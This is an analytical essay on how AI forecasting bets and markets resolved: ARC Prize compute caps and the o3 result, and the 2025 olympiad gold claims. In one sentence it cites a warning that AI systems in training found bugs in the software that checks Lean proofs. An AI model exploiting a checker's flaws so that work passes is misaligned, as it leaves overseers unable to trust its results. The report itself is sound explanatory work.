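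The word "like" in "Transformer-like" adds to the difficulty. Some state-space layers can be rewritten as a simplified form of attention, so a generous judge could call even a network without ordinary attention Transformer-like. Barnett saw this problem when he wrote Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*. That market also concerns a "transformer-like architecture", but he names the required components, including multi-head self-attention, and lists the modifications he will accept.

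A definition wouldn't help if nobody outside the company knows what is in the winning model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models. Lambert guessed there was about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models used running-summary layers. If exactly one does, and each of the three is equally likely to lead most benchmarks, the chance that a hybrid leads is about 17%. If there is then an even chance that the bettors decide a hybrid isn't Transformer-like, Rush's chance of winning is about 8%. These assumptions are rough, but they show how much of the remaining doubt is about the meaning of "Transformer-like" and the models' undisclosed designs.

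In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave Frankle's side a 98% chance. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's market on the same proposition gave it 64%. The lack of a definition of "Transformer-like" probably contributed to the gap, since the two groups may have read the term differently. But hybrids also became more common between the two dates, and Manifold's traders bet only play money.

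The bet has less than a month to run. A default rule for hybrids and secret designs would have avoided both problems. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* was to resolve "yes" if the result was too close to call, because no other design would then have clearly overtaken the Transformer. A similar rule here would have given Frankle the win unless Rush could show that something else was in front. Without one, the two will have to agree on an answer, possibly about a model that neither can inspect.

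## Compute limits in the 2024 ARC Prize and the o3 result

Frankle and Rush may have to judge a model whose design they can't see. The ARC Prize, which the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in June 2024, avoids that problem because it pays only for code that its author publishes. It also caps computing power. In December 2024 a closed OpenAI model passed the prize's target score, but only by spending far more on computing than the organisers' limits allowed.

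### The puzzles and the reason for a cap

Chollet published the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each one shows typically three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling each enclosed shape with red, turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language, or any knowledge beyond what a young child knows about objects, shapes and counting. According to ARC Prize, two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

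Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks from little information. A high score alone doesn't show this, because a program can get one by brute force. For example, a small language of 100 grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, allows 100 million four-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. A computer can run them all on the example pairs and keep any that reproduce every pair, without judging which rules are plausible. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* warned that for anyone with a data centre this "wouldn't even be that expensive". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) adds that basic enumeration could reach up to 50% years ago, while the language model GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

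Limited compute was the most common complaint when the prize opened, and ARC Prize (2024) replied that a cap forces researchers to deal with efficiency. The cap does this only indirectly, because it limits chips and hours, whereas the efficiency in Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns experience and prior knowledge. Every entrant sees the same few examples of each rule, so systems differ in how much they learned beforehand and how much they search during the test. The cap limits only the search.

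### Two tracks in 2024

The prize contest ran on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. A program had 12 hours on a single Nvidia P100 GPU to attempt 100 private puzzles, or a little over seven minutes each. The previous contest had allowed five hours on a weaker chip, and the organisers raised the limit because the best entry of 2023 had used all its time. The first team to reach 85% would win $600,000.

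The organisers called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary". They had considered 95% or more, and at the launch they wrongly described 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles. They said that if somebody beat the target privately with a closed system, the prize would stay open until somebody reproduced the work in public.

The contest's ban on internet access also kept out GPT-4 and other commercial models. *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* includes the objection that a contest with such rules tests open-source programs, while Chollet's claims are about AI in general. One reply there is that the organisers can't keep test puzzles secret if entrants send them to outside companies.

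People still wanted to know how the commercial models would do, so the organisers added a public leaderboard with different rules.

| | Kaggle contest | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 100 private | 400 public, with a check on 100 "semi-private" |
| Internet and commercial models | banned | allowed |
| Computing | one P100 GPU for 12 hours | any hardware, up to $10,000 in running costs |
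| Money | $600,000 for 85%, plus smaller prizes | no prizes, but up to $2,500 of costs refunded |

The organisers don't publish the semi-private puzzles, but they do send them to companies' servers, so some could leak. The $10,000 limit covers only the test itself. ARC Prize's current rules, the *Official Testing Policy*, set no limit on spending on training a model beforehand.

For most of 2024, the public leaderboard's looser rules helped surprisingly little. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, led the leaderboard when it opened. His program had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and picked the most promising. It scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. But when ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners, it noted that the two tracks had progressed at about the same pace, although public entrants had roughly 1,000 times the compute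 budget.

### The best score in the contest won nothing

Nobody reached 85% on Kaggle. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code closed. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) made open code a condition of both winning a prize and appearing on the leaderboard, and teams had until November 24, two weeks after the contest ended, to publish. First prize therefore went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The organisers still used MindsAI's 55.5% when they reported how far the state of the art had advanced.

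Because of this two-point difference, almost everyone on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open was wrong about the winning score. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) asked for the score of the first-prize winner. The crowd's final forecast gave a 94% chance to the range from 55% to 70%, and only a 2% chance to the correct range, from 40% to 55%. Forecasters probably watched the top score and paid less attention to whether whoever achieved it would publish.

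The site addressed this in 2025, but inconsistently. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) would still count a model whose makers refused the licensing obligations. A companion question, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), excluded a model disqualified for any reason. The two questions would have resolved on different systems if another leading team had kept its code closed, but the winning team, NVARC, published its code.

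In 2025, ARC Prize began requiring teams to publish their solutions before they received their final scores, so a team could no longer learn that it had the best program and then decide to keep it private. MindsAI entered again that year, came third and published its solution.

### Six samples or 1,024

OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20, 2024, six weeks after the contest closed. ARC Prize had tested a preview version at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other.

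| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

Companies measure and price a model's text in tokens, which are fragments of words. Dividing the semi-private totals by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. The expensive run used more tokens because it made about 170 times as many attempts, not because each attempt was longer. OpenAI did not explain how the system chose among the attempts. ARC Prize guessed that a second model evaluated them, while a Manifold user described the system as taking a consensus of the 1,024 answers.

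o3's larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle and its smaller run took 1.3 minutes. OpenAI could run many attempts in parallel, so a time limit without a hardware limit, like the one in Christiano's olympiad bet, would have done little to limit how much compute it used.

The cost is much less certain than the score, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, which implies a price of $60 per million tokens. No figure was given for the larger run. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which was about ten times as high. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 per puzzle to about $30,000. In December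 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

Applying each price to the semi-private runs gives these costs:

| Price used | Six samples, all 100 puzzles | Per puzzle | 1,024 samples, all 100 puzzles | Per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, $60 | $2,000 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| March 2025, about $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $3.4 million | $34,200 |
| December 2025, $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

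At the March price, the same six-sample run would have cost twice the $10,000 limit. The larger run cost at least 34 times the limit at every price.

A dollar cap based on retail prices has a real weakness, because a company sets its own prices and could presumably bring a model under the cap by charging less for it. ARC Prize uses retail prices because outsiders can check them, while a company's internal costs are secret.

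### Why 87.5% won no prize

The six-sample run met the public leaderboard's cost limit and took first place there, but its score of 75.7% was below the target. The 1,024-sample run passed the target but exceeded the cost limit. Even a run that met both requirements would not have won OpenAI the $600,000, because the public leaderboard never offered a prize.

Both o3 runs failed nearly every condition of the Kaggle prize, so a higher compute limit alone would not have made them eligible. The contest had closed. The model ran on OpenAI's servers rather than on one P100 without internet access, and OpenAI didn't publish it. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private puzzles, but the prize depended on the private ones.

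Whether o3 belonged on the leaderboard is also debatable. The organisers had promised to publish reproducible open-source code with each high score, and no outsider could rerun o3. But from the first day they had listed GPT-4o and other closed models that they tested themselves. They evidently treated o3 the same way, although it was not on sale as those models were.

### Practice puzzles and the o3 that OpenAI released

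OpenAI told the organisers that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which would be 300 of the 400. Critics said this undermined the result, since the benchmark is supposed to measure how a system copes with something new.

The organisers reply that the training puzzles exist for this purpose. They show the format and the basic concepts, and the test puzzles have different rules. People don't need such practice to do the puzzles, so the comparison with them is still somewhat generous to o3. ARC Prize also acknowledged that it had not tested a version without the training and couldn't tell how much difference the training made.

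Memorisation of test puzzles is a more serious possibility, but it probably doesn't explain much of o3's score. The answers to the public evaluation puzzles are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many language models learn from. A model that had memorised them should do much better on those puzzles than on the semi-private set, which is unpublished. The o3 preview scored seven points higher on the public set with six samples and four points higher with 1,024. ARC Prize's current policy accepts a gap of up to ten points, because the public puzzles are easier. By comparison, a program that had won an earlier contest in 2020 scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones.

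The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same semi-private puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The organisers kept that result off the leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%.

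OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released model could read images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI also said that it hadn't trained the new model directly on ARC puzzles. Because the models differed in so many ways, we can't tell from the lower score how much the preview had gained from its practice puzzles. Since the two models scored differently, a forecasting question about "o3" would have needed to specify which one counted.

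### How forecasting questions treated the expensive run

Greenblatt had written a Manifold question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, that allowed closed models and applied a limit "roughly in line" with the leaderboard's $10,000. Greenblatt warned that it was unclear how to treat a private model with no known price, and o3 turned out to be one. This didn't affect the resolution, because the 1,024-sample run was over the limit on any reasonable estimate. The part of the question with a deadline of January 1, 2025 resolved "no".

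The six-sample run scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short of the 340 it needed. At the original price, $10,000 would have paid for nearly nine samples per puzzle. Going from six samples to 1,024, about 7.4 doublings, raised the score by 8.7 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, nine samples would have scored about 83.5%. Early doublings often help more than later ones, so a run that spent the full $10,000 might have passed, but nobody tried it. One trader, who had evidently bet on the headline score, complained of losing play money by "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

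Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had the opposite result, resolving to December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Both o3 scores above 85% came from the 1,024-sample setting, so the question evidently counted a run that Greenblatt's had excluded. The four forecasters on the Metaculus question had a median date of July 2026. Eleven forecasters on a question with nearly the same title, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had a median date of July 2025.

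Other authors tied their questions to the prize, which made o3 irrelevant but left the questions exposed to changes in the prize. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required 85% on the private puzzles, and its author promised to keep that bar even if the organisers changed theirs. In 2025 the organisers kept the 85% bar but replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, which the promise didn't cover. The choice of set mattered because the best entry of 2025 scored 24% on the new private puzzles, while a large ensemble of Kaggle programs had already reached 81% on the old ones. A later Manifold question on the prize avoids this problem by asking whether the ARC Prize Foundation announces an award and pays out any of the money.

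One question set a compute limit based on a mistake. Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* asked whether a model would match o3's score in the expensive run, and OpenAI's announced scores on two other tests, using at most a million tokens per question. Its author believed that o3 had used 5.7 billion tokens on each ARC puzzle, but that was the total for all 100 puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each. The model had actually used 57 million tokens per puzzle, or 56,000 per attempt, so it was already far below the limit if tokens were counted per attempt. The author considered cancelling the market but resolved it "yes" in December 2025 because doing otherwise "would feel unfair to the holders".

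### Whether the cap only delayed recognition

Critics of the cap can argue that a capability exists once somebody demonstrates it, whatever the cost, and that prices then fall. The record since 2024 partly supports them. If the Manifold market resolved correctly, some model matched 87.5% within a year using at most a million tokens per puzzle. At $80 per million tokens, the 100 semi-private puzzles would cost at most $8,000, which is within the cap. This suggests that the cap would have delayed a "yes" by about a year, but the evidence is rough because the market's author didn't check the token count very rigorously.

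The compute needed for lower scores fell even faster. In 2024, Greenblatt used GPT-4o and a large number of draft programs to score 43%. In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

That second example also supports the case for the cap. Its defenders wanted researchers to look for methods that need less computation, and some did. Prize money would have been less useful as a reward for making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, since OpenAI hardly needed the incentive to do that. The cap also kept the contest open to small teams, which is close to Hutter's reason for limiting hardware in his compression prize. At the original price, even the six-sample run cost about $20 per puzzle, while the organisers could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one.

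ARC Prize published the 87.5% score on the day of the announcement, even though that run was over the limit, alongside the score that met it, and called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". It argued that no amount of computing would have got GPT-4 to o3's results, so brute force was not the whole explanation. The delay mainly affected people who had copied the $10,000 limit into a forecasting question. A prize sponsor can use such a limit to define what it wants to pay for, but including it in a forecast of what AI can do means also guessing prices, and estimates of o3's cost changed tenfold in three months.

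The organisers have since moved towards reporting both. After o3, they required every result to include its cost, and their leaderboard now plots cost against score. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so a forecaster who uses it as a resolution source could miss the next result like o3's.

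## The olympiad gold claims of July 2025: tools, time and human help

ARC Prize had published its limits before o3 exceeded them. When AI companies attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad seven months later, they had no comparable rules. One of the coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that "no formal agreements or regulations or parameters" covered AI entries. Each company therefore chose its own conditions, and the public learned of them only when it announced its score.

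On June 28, before the claims were made, Kevin Buzzard listed the problems he expected in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) began. A company using Lean could choose how to translate each question, and might privately try several versions until its program made progress. A company using ordinary prose could produce a hundred solutions, let its staff pick the best and then mark it itself. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work, and a company that did badly could keep quiet about having tried. Buzzard had suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers but got no reply. He was also nervous because people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether an AI had met the IMO Grand Challenge.

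The companies that cooperated with the IMO had a few ground rules, which covered logistics but not what the AI could use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had to submit its proofs by July 18. According to the AI commentator Mikhail Samin, IMO officials met the cooperating companies on July 16 and agreed on a date for announcements.

### Four entries and their conditions

Four companies announced results between July 19 and July 28. All eventually had proofs for the first five problems, and none solved Problem 6.

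| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 | 35 | 30 by the deadline | five problems solved, worth 35 |
| Form of proof | ordinary prose | ordinary prose | Lean, with a separate geometry program | Lean, with a separate geometry program |
| Time | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper | three days, then four more for Problem 1 | not given |
| Tools | none | none reported | proof checker, geometry engine | proof checker, geometry engine, programming tools |
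| Internet | none | none reported | not stated | not stated |
| Who translated the problems | nobody | nobody | human experts | Harmonic's staff |
| Who marked the proofs | three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators | IMO certified the score | proof-checking software |
| Not disclosed | hardware, number of attempts, prompts | hardware, number of attempts, prompts, contents of the solution collection | total hardware | total hardware, running time |

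OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two OpenAI researchers describe a three-person team that began preparing only a few months before the contest. The model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The model scored 35, the minimum for gold, but only 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

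OpenAI presented the model as a general reasoner rather than an olympiad specialist, and its researchers wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. But a general method can still get a good deal of specific preparation, and one of the researchers said the contest had inspired the team to "push specifically for that".

DeepMind's model also read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the company gave this version of Gemini extra training on theorem proving and other multi-step problems, along with general tips and "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions. The announcement doesn't mention tools, but Willison, in a post with the same title, wrote that Gemini had neither tools nor internet access.

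The word "access" leaves unclear whether Gemini learned from the solutions before the contest, as every serious contestant does, or could look them up while it worked, like a student who brings a book of past solutions into the exam. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that OpenAI's model had used no tools and had not retrieved documents during the test.

ByteDance's entry had much more time. The company's research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported that its program spent two seconds on Problem 2 (the geometry question), three days each on Problems 3 and 4, and one day on Problem 5. For Problem 1, it had found only the correct construction by the deadline, which earned two points. The IMO certified a total of 30 points, enough for silver. ByteDance Seed's English announcement says the team then made "additional attempts" and, after four more days, had a 4,000-line proof of Problem 1.

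People have since described ByteDance's entry as both silver and gold. The summary of *Seed-Prover* (2025), the research team's paper, says the team took part in the contest and fully proved five of the six problems. The paper separates the four proved in time from the fifth, which came late, only further down. Harmonic's paper credits ByteDance with a gold-medal score. But the notes published with the proofs, in ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover*, say the IMO did not score the late proof, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) still called the result silver in December. A question that asked only whether an AI had "solved five problems from the 2025 IMO" would have resolved yes based on the late proof.

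The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) gives no running time for the program built by Harmonic, a mathematical AI start-up. The program used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of its reasoning process in parallel. When it failed to find a proof, it could retrain itself on those attempts and try again. Like AlphaProof in 2024, it would therefore fail Myers's proposed freeze rule.

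Neither Lean entry would clearly have met a single-system requirement, because both handed geometry to a separate program and used another language model to propose answers. OpenAI and DeepMind each described one model that handled every subject, but the descriptions don't show whether a second model checked or chose its drafts.

### What "no tools" leaves open

For the two prose entries, "no tools" meant that the model could not run code, check a proof in Lean or search the web. The restriction on code matters because a computer can test thousands of small cases of a problem in seconds. But the phrase doesn't limit how many copies of the model can work at once, how they share ideas or what chooses among their drafts.

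Luong and Lockhart say Gemini used "parallel thinking": it explored several possible solutions at once and could combine them before answering. They don't say how many solutions it explored. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said the team had greatly increased the computing its model used while answering, so that it could think for hours, but OpenAI gave no figure for the hardware.

As with o3, a time limit does little to restrict parallel computation. In four and a half hours, 1,000 copies of a model can do about 188 days of work on each paper. Whether the extra work helps depends on whether the copies can build on each other's progress and whether the system can identify good proofs. Without Lean to check its proofs, a system that writes in prose has to rely on its own assessment or another model's.

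There are signs that OpenAI's system could judge its own work. Hsu said the project had developed ways to grade outputs that don't have a single correct answer. The system also declined to answer Problem 6, and Alexander Wei, who led the project, said the model "knew" that it had no correct solution. The ability to reject a bad proof would also help a system pick the best of many drafts. Wei didn't want to go into much detail about the setup, so outsiders can't tell whether the system chose its answers that way.

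Problem 6 shows that extra attempts can't always make up for a low chance of success on each one. Suppose a company made 1,000 independent attempts and had a perfect checker. If the model had a 0.3% chance per attempt, it would find a solution about 95% of the time, so a failure would suggest that the true chance was lower. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts they made, so a blank answer could mean that the model narrowly missed or that it had almost no chance.

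A reader who has only the finished proofs also can't check what the prompts contained. A commenter on the coordinator's post pointed out that including the number 6 in a prompt for Problem 4 would be cheating, because 6 is an important part of the answer. Nobody has produced evidence that either company did this, and DeepMind described its hints as general.

### Problems that ask for an answer

Four of the five problems the systems solved asked for both an answer and a proof, a combination that is awkward to handle in Lean.

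Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant *c* that satisfies a certain bound for a whole family of functions. The answer is 4. A student has to discover this, show that 4 always works and show that nothing smaller does. If the Lean statement left *c* blank, a program could use the loophole that Lean users had argued about for years and answer with a definition. So the two companies that used Lean took roughly these steps:

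1. A language model worked on the problem in ordinary prose and proposed an answer. Harmonic's model could use basic programming tools for this, while ByteDance used its general model Seed1.6-Thinking.
2. A person wrote a Lean statement of the problem with a proposed answer in it, such as "the smallest such constant is 4".
3. The proving program tried to prove the statement. Both companies' programs could also try to disprove statements, which can expose a wrong guess.

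The AI still found the answers, which the Grand Challenge's "easy mode" would have given it. But the method divides the work between two programs with a human step in between, since ByteDance's experts wrote their translations after the model had made its guesses. If the model offered more than one candidate, a person or a program had to choose which to try first, and *Seed-Prover* doesn't explain how.

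*Aristotle* reports that people wrote formal mathematics only when translating the six problems. The program itself translated its many intermediate results, called lemmas. Outsiders can check the published Lean statements against the official problems, so a dishonest translation would be fairly easy to catch. It is harder to tell whether an honest translation happened to suit the program, which is what Buzzard had worried about.

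Lean also forced Harmonic's program to be precise. One of its prose drafts for Problem 4 confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. The error would be easy to miss in fluent writing, but the program had to fix it before Lean would accept the proof. The checking isn't foolproof, though. Myers warned in June that it was harder than people had hoped to confirm that a Lean file proves what it is supposed to prove, and that AI systems in training had found bugs in the software that checks such files.

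ByteDance's search also shows that "one submission" is a poor measure of the effort behind a proof. In its heaviest setting, which it needed for Problems 1, 3 and 4, the program starts with about 5,000 conjectures about a problem and tries to prove or disprove each. The lightest search allows the equivalent of 64 to 256 complete drafts per conjecture. If the program used that full allowance on every conjecture, it would write the equivalent of 320,000 to 1.28 million drafts before it assembled the final proof. Lean discards the failed drafts, so the team submits only one proof.

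### Tao's seven changes and the reply

After the contest, Terence Tao asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a team of six human students and their leader. He listed seven changes that could greatly raise the students' score, even though they would still write their own solutions. The AI entries resemble his examples to different degrees.

| Change for the human team | What is known about the AI entries |
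|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that fits months of thought into 4.5 hours | ByteDance took days. OpenAI and DeepMind took 4.5 hours on undisclosed hardware. Harmonic gave no time. |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | People translated them into Lean for ByteDance and Harmonic. OpenAI and DeepMind used the official text. |
| Calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | ByteDance and Harmonic used Lean. OpenAI ruled out tools. DeepMind's solution collection may have worked like a textbook. |
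| The six students work together and share partial results | Gemini could combine parallel ideas. The two Lean programs reused lemmas from different attempts. OpenAI didn't say. |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | DeepMind supplied general tips. No company reported stepping in. |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Lean selected valid proofs. OpenAI and DeepMind didn't explain how their systems selected drafts. |
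| A team without a good solution withdraws and nobody hears about it | Nobody outside knows how many companies did this. |

Tao thought such changes to the test conditions could turn students who might not reliably win even bronze into reliable gold medallists. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, when companies had chosen their own conditions. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest, and said he wasn't singling out one company.

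Defenders of the results accept that these details matter when comparing models, but think they barely change the larger conclusion. They argue that most high-school students would still score zero with extra time, teammates and general advice. They also consider parallel work fair, because anyone using AI on a real problem can run many copies too. They find it remarkable that a language model can write proofs of this standard at all, when a year earlier such models were far from doing so.

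This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the results were a trick, but it is a less convincing answer to Tao, whose example was about students near the medal boundaries rather than typical ones. Forecasters had bet on such a boundary, so a difference of one medal could decide who won. ByteDance's program shows how much the time allowed can matter by itself. Within four and a half hours per paper, it probably had a complete solution only to the geometry problem, worth seven points, which would earn a student an honourable mention. It had 30 points after three days, enough for a silver medal, and, if the late proof counts, 35 after about a week, enough for gold.

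The choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five easier problems required little that existing models hadn't already shown, and that several could be solved by a "just do what's obvious" approach. Third problems are usually among the hardest, but Problem 3 was rated only 25 on a difficulty scale that olympiad followers use. *Seed-Prover* gives the second problem of 2017 a rating of 40. So an AI could reach gold in 2025 without solving anything very hard. Christiano had allowed for a favourable set of problems like this in his forecast. The choice of problems mattered less by July 2026, when systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

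### What the IMO did and did not confirm

On July 19, its closing day, the IMO said that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, warned that the IMO couldn't validate their methods, but added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI produces it.

In DeepMind's announcement two days later, Dolinar confirmed that the company had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score". He called the solutions astonishing in many respects and said the graders had found them clear and precise.

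The two statements are compatible. The first says that the IMO can't vouch for how the proofs were produced, and the second confirms that they were correct. DeepMind made the same distinction in a note at the end of its announcement, which says the IMO's review did not cover DeepMind's system, processes or underlying model.

The title of DeepMind's announcement is easy to misread, because "officially" applies only to Gemini's marks. When a student wins a gold medal, the IMO can also vouch for the conditions, since invigilators watched the student work alone with pen and paper and stop on time. DeepMind's claims that Gemini kept to the time limit and worked straight from the official problems may well be true, but they rest on the company's word. A bet that requires only a gold-level score can therefore rely on the IMO for DeepMind's result, while one that also requires the 4.5-hour limit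 has to rely on DeepMind.

Some people involved with the contest doubted even the marking. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from July 22, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators for their opinion is very different from the full process. Students' marks come from confidential marking schemes and from discussions among coordinators and team leaders, which keep the standard consistent. The coordinator who described the lack of rules saw company representatives carry laptops around the closing party and ask coordinators to mark solutions on the spot.

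The people who made these complaints didn't name the companies that were at the party with laptops. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO approved DeepMind's score. It did not approve OpenAI's, and Myers, who was at the contest, believed that none of the 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's proofs. Marks from a panel that the company chose are weaker evidence than marks from an independent panel, even if the members are experts and must agree. However, both companies published their proofs, and a reader who went through three of the problems expected full marks for both. The scores are probably right, and the more serious uncertainty is about the conditions under which the systems worked.

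OpenAI's timing caused a separate argument. The company announced its result on July 19, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Brown said a member of the IMO's board had asked OpenAI only to wait until the ceremony was over. He also said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a formal version of the contest that used Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on proofs in prose.

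Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the party. She let him report that the jury and coordinators generally thought it rude to announce AI results so soon, when attention should be on the students. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week. According to Samin, the companies at the July 16 meeting had agreed to publish on July 28 or later. DeepMind got permission to publish on July 21, ByteDance followed on July 23 after confirming its score with the IMO, and Harmonic published on July 28.

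## How prediction markets settled the olympiad gold claims

Thousands of people had bet on whether an AI would win gold, so someone had to decide whether one had after the four companies announced their results. Several markets had almost the same title but different rules about which AI could count and who decided the outcome, so the same proofs led to a yes in one market and a no in another.

| Market | AI that counts | "Yes" before the contest | Outcome |
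|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | built before the contest, 4.5 hours per paper | 45% (July 12) | yes |
| Manifold, any AI system | not trained on the problems, 4.5 hours per paper | 38% (July 9) | its rules point to yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | one that outsiders could run before the contest | | no (July 29) |
| Kalshi | winner of one of two named prizes | 30% (spring) | its contract points to no |
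| Polymarket | winner of one of the same two prizes | | "no" at 99.9 cents in the last trades |

### Christiano concedes

The market on the bet drew about 2,900 traders. Its price had reached about 85% around the start of 2025 but stood at 45% on Manifold three days before the first paper. Traders had some reason for doubt, because in the spring they had discussed a test in which leading language models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. Gemini 2.5 then scored about 25%, but it took the test two weeks after the problems came out, and one trader seemed to suspect that the model had seen them.

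OpenAI's announcement on July 19 pushed the market price to 93%. Commenters on Christiano's original post disagreed about whether the result settled the bet. One thought it didn't yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it matched Yudkowsky's phrase about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

Christiano's detailed terms were already public in June, when *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to them and called them thorough. The results from OpenAI and DeepMind fit these terms well. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, so both companies reached gold even with the ban on partial credit. Both reported keeping to 4.5 hours per paper. OpenAI announced its score three days after the second paper and DeepMind five days after it, within the week in which Christiano would presume that nobody had adjusted the system. Neither company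 disclosed how many full attempts it had made, so he still had to trust them on that point.

The two Lean entries alone would probably have led to a "no" resolution because ByteDance took days and Harmonic gave no running time, although their proofs were just as correct.

Yudkowsky had earlier told a trader on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. Christiano's confirmation was enough to settle the market, which had resolved "yes" by October. Some copies of the market's page carry the label "resolved Dec 9" with the result "N/A". Those copies date from before the olympiad, so the label can't mean that the "yes" was later cancelled. It probably belongs to a version of the market that used a different currency.

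Manifold's market on any AI system had looser rules. When a trader asked whether several language models working together would count, the creator replied that many AI systems already consist of smaller ones. Systems could use unlimited computing power within the 4.5 hours, and developers could adjust a system after seeing the problems, provided that it hadn't trained on them. Traders objected that a company could make small changes to suit the exam problems. The creator agreed, but could not think of a check that would prevent this and still accept a result like AlphaProof's in 2024 if it had met the time limit.

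The rules defined gold as roughly the performance of the top 50 students. Only 26 students scored above 35, so the two prose entries were level with 27th place and should have been enough for a "yes". Oddly, the market with looser rules had a lower price. The dates differ by three days, but the market on the bet also stayed open until December, which left time for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a later result.

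A smaller market, Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?*, resolved "yes" for 2025 but "no" for 2024, even though DeepMind's systems earned 28 points that year, enough for silver. The creator mainly required developers to finish writing and training the AI before the contest, but AlphaProof had continued to learn from variants of the problems. It also took up to three days to run, which may have counted against it.

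### Two prizes that a private model could not win

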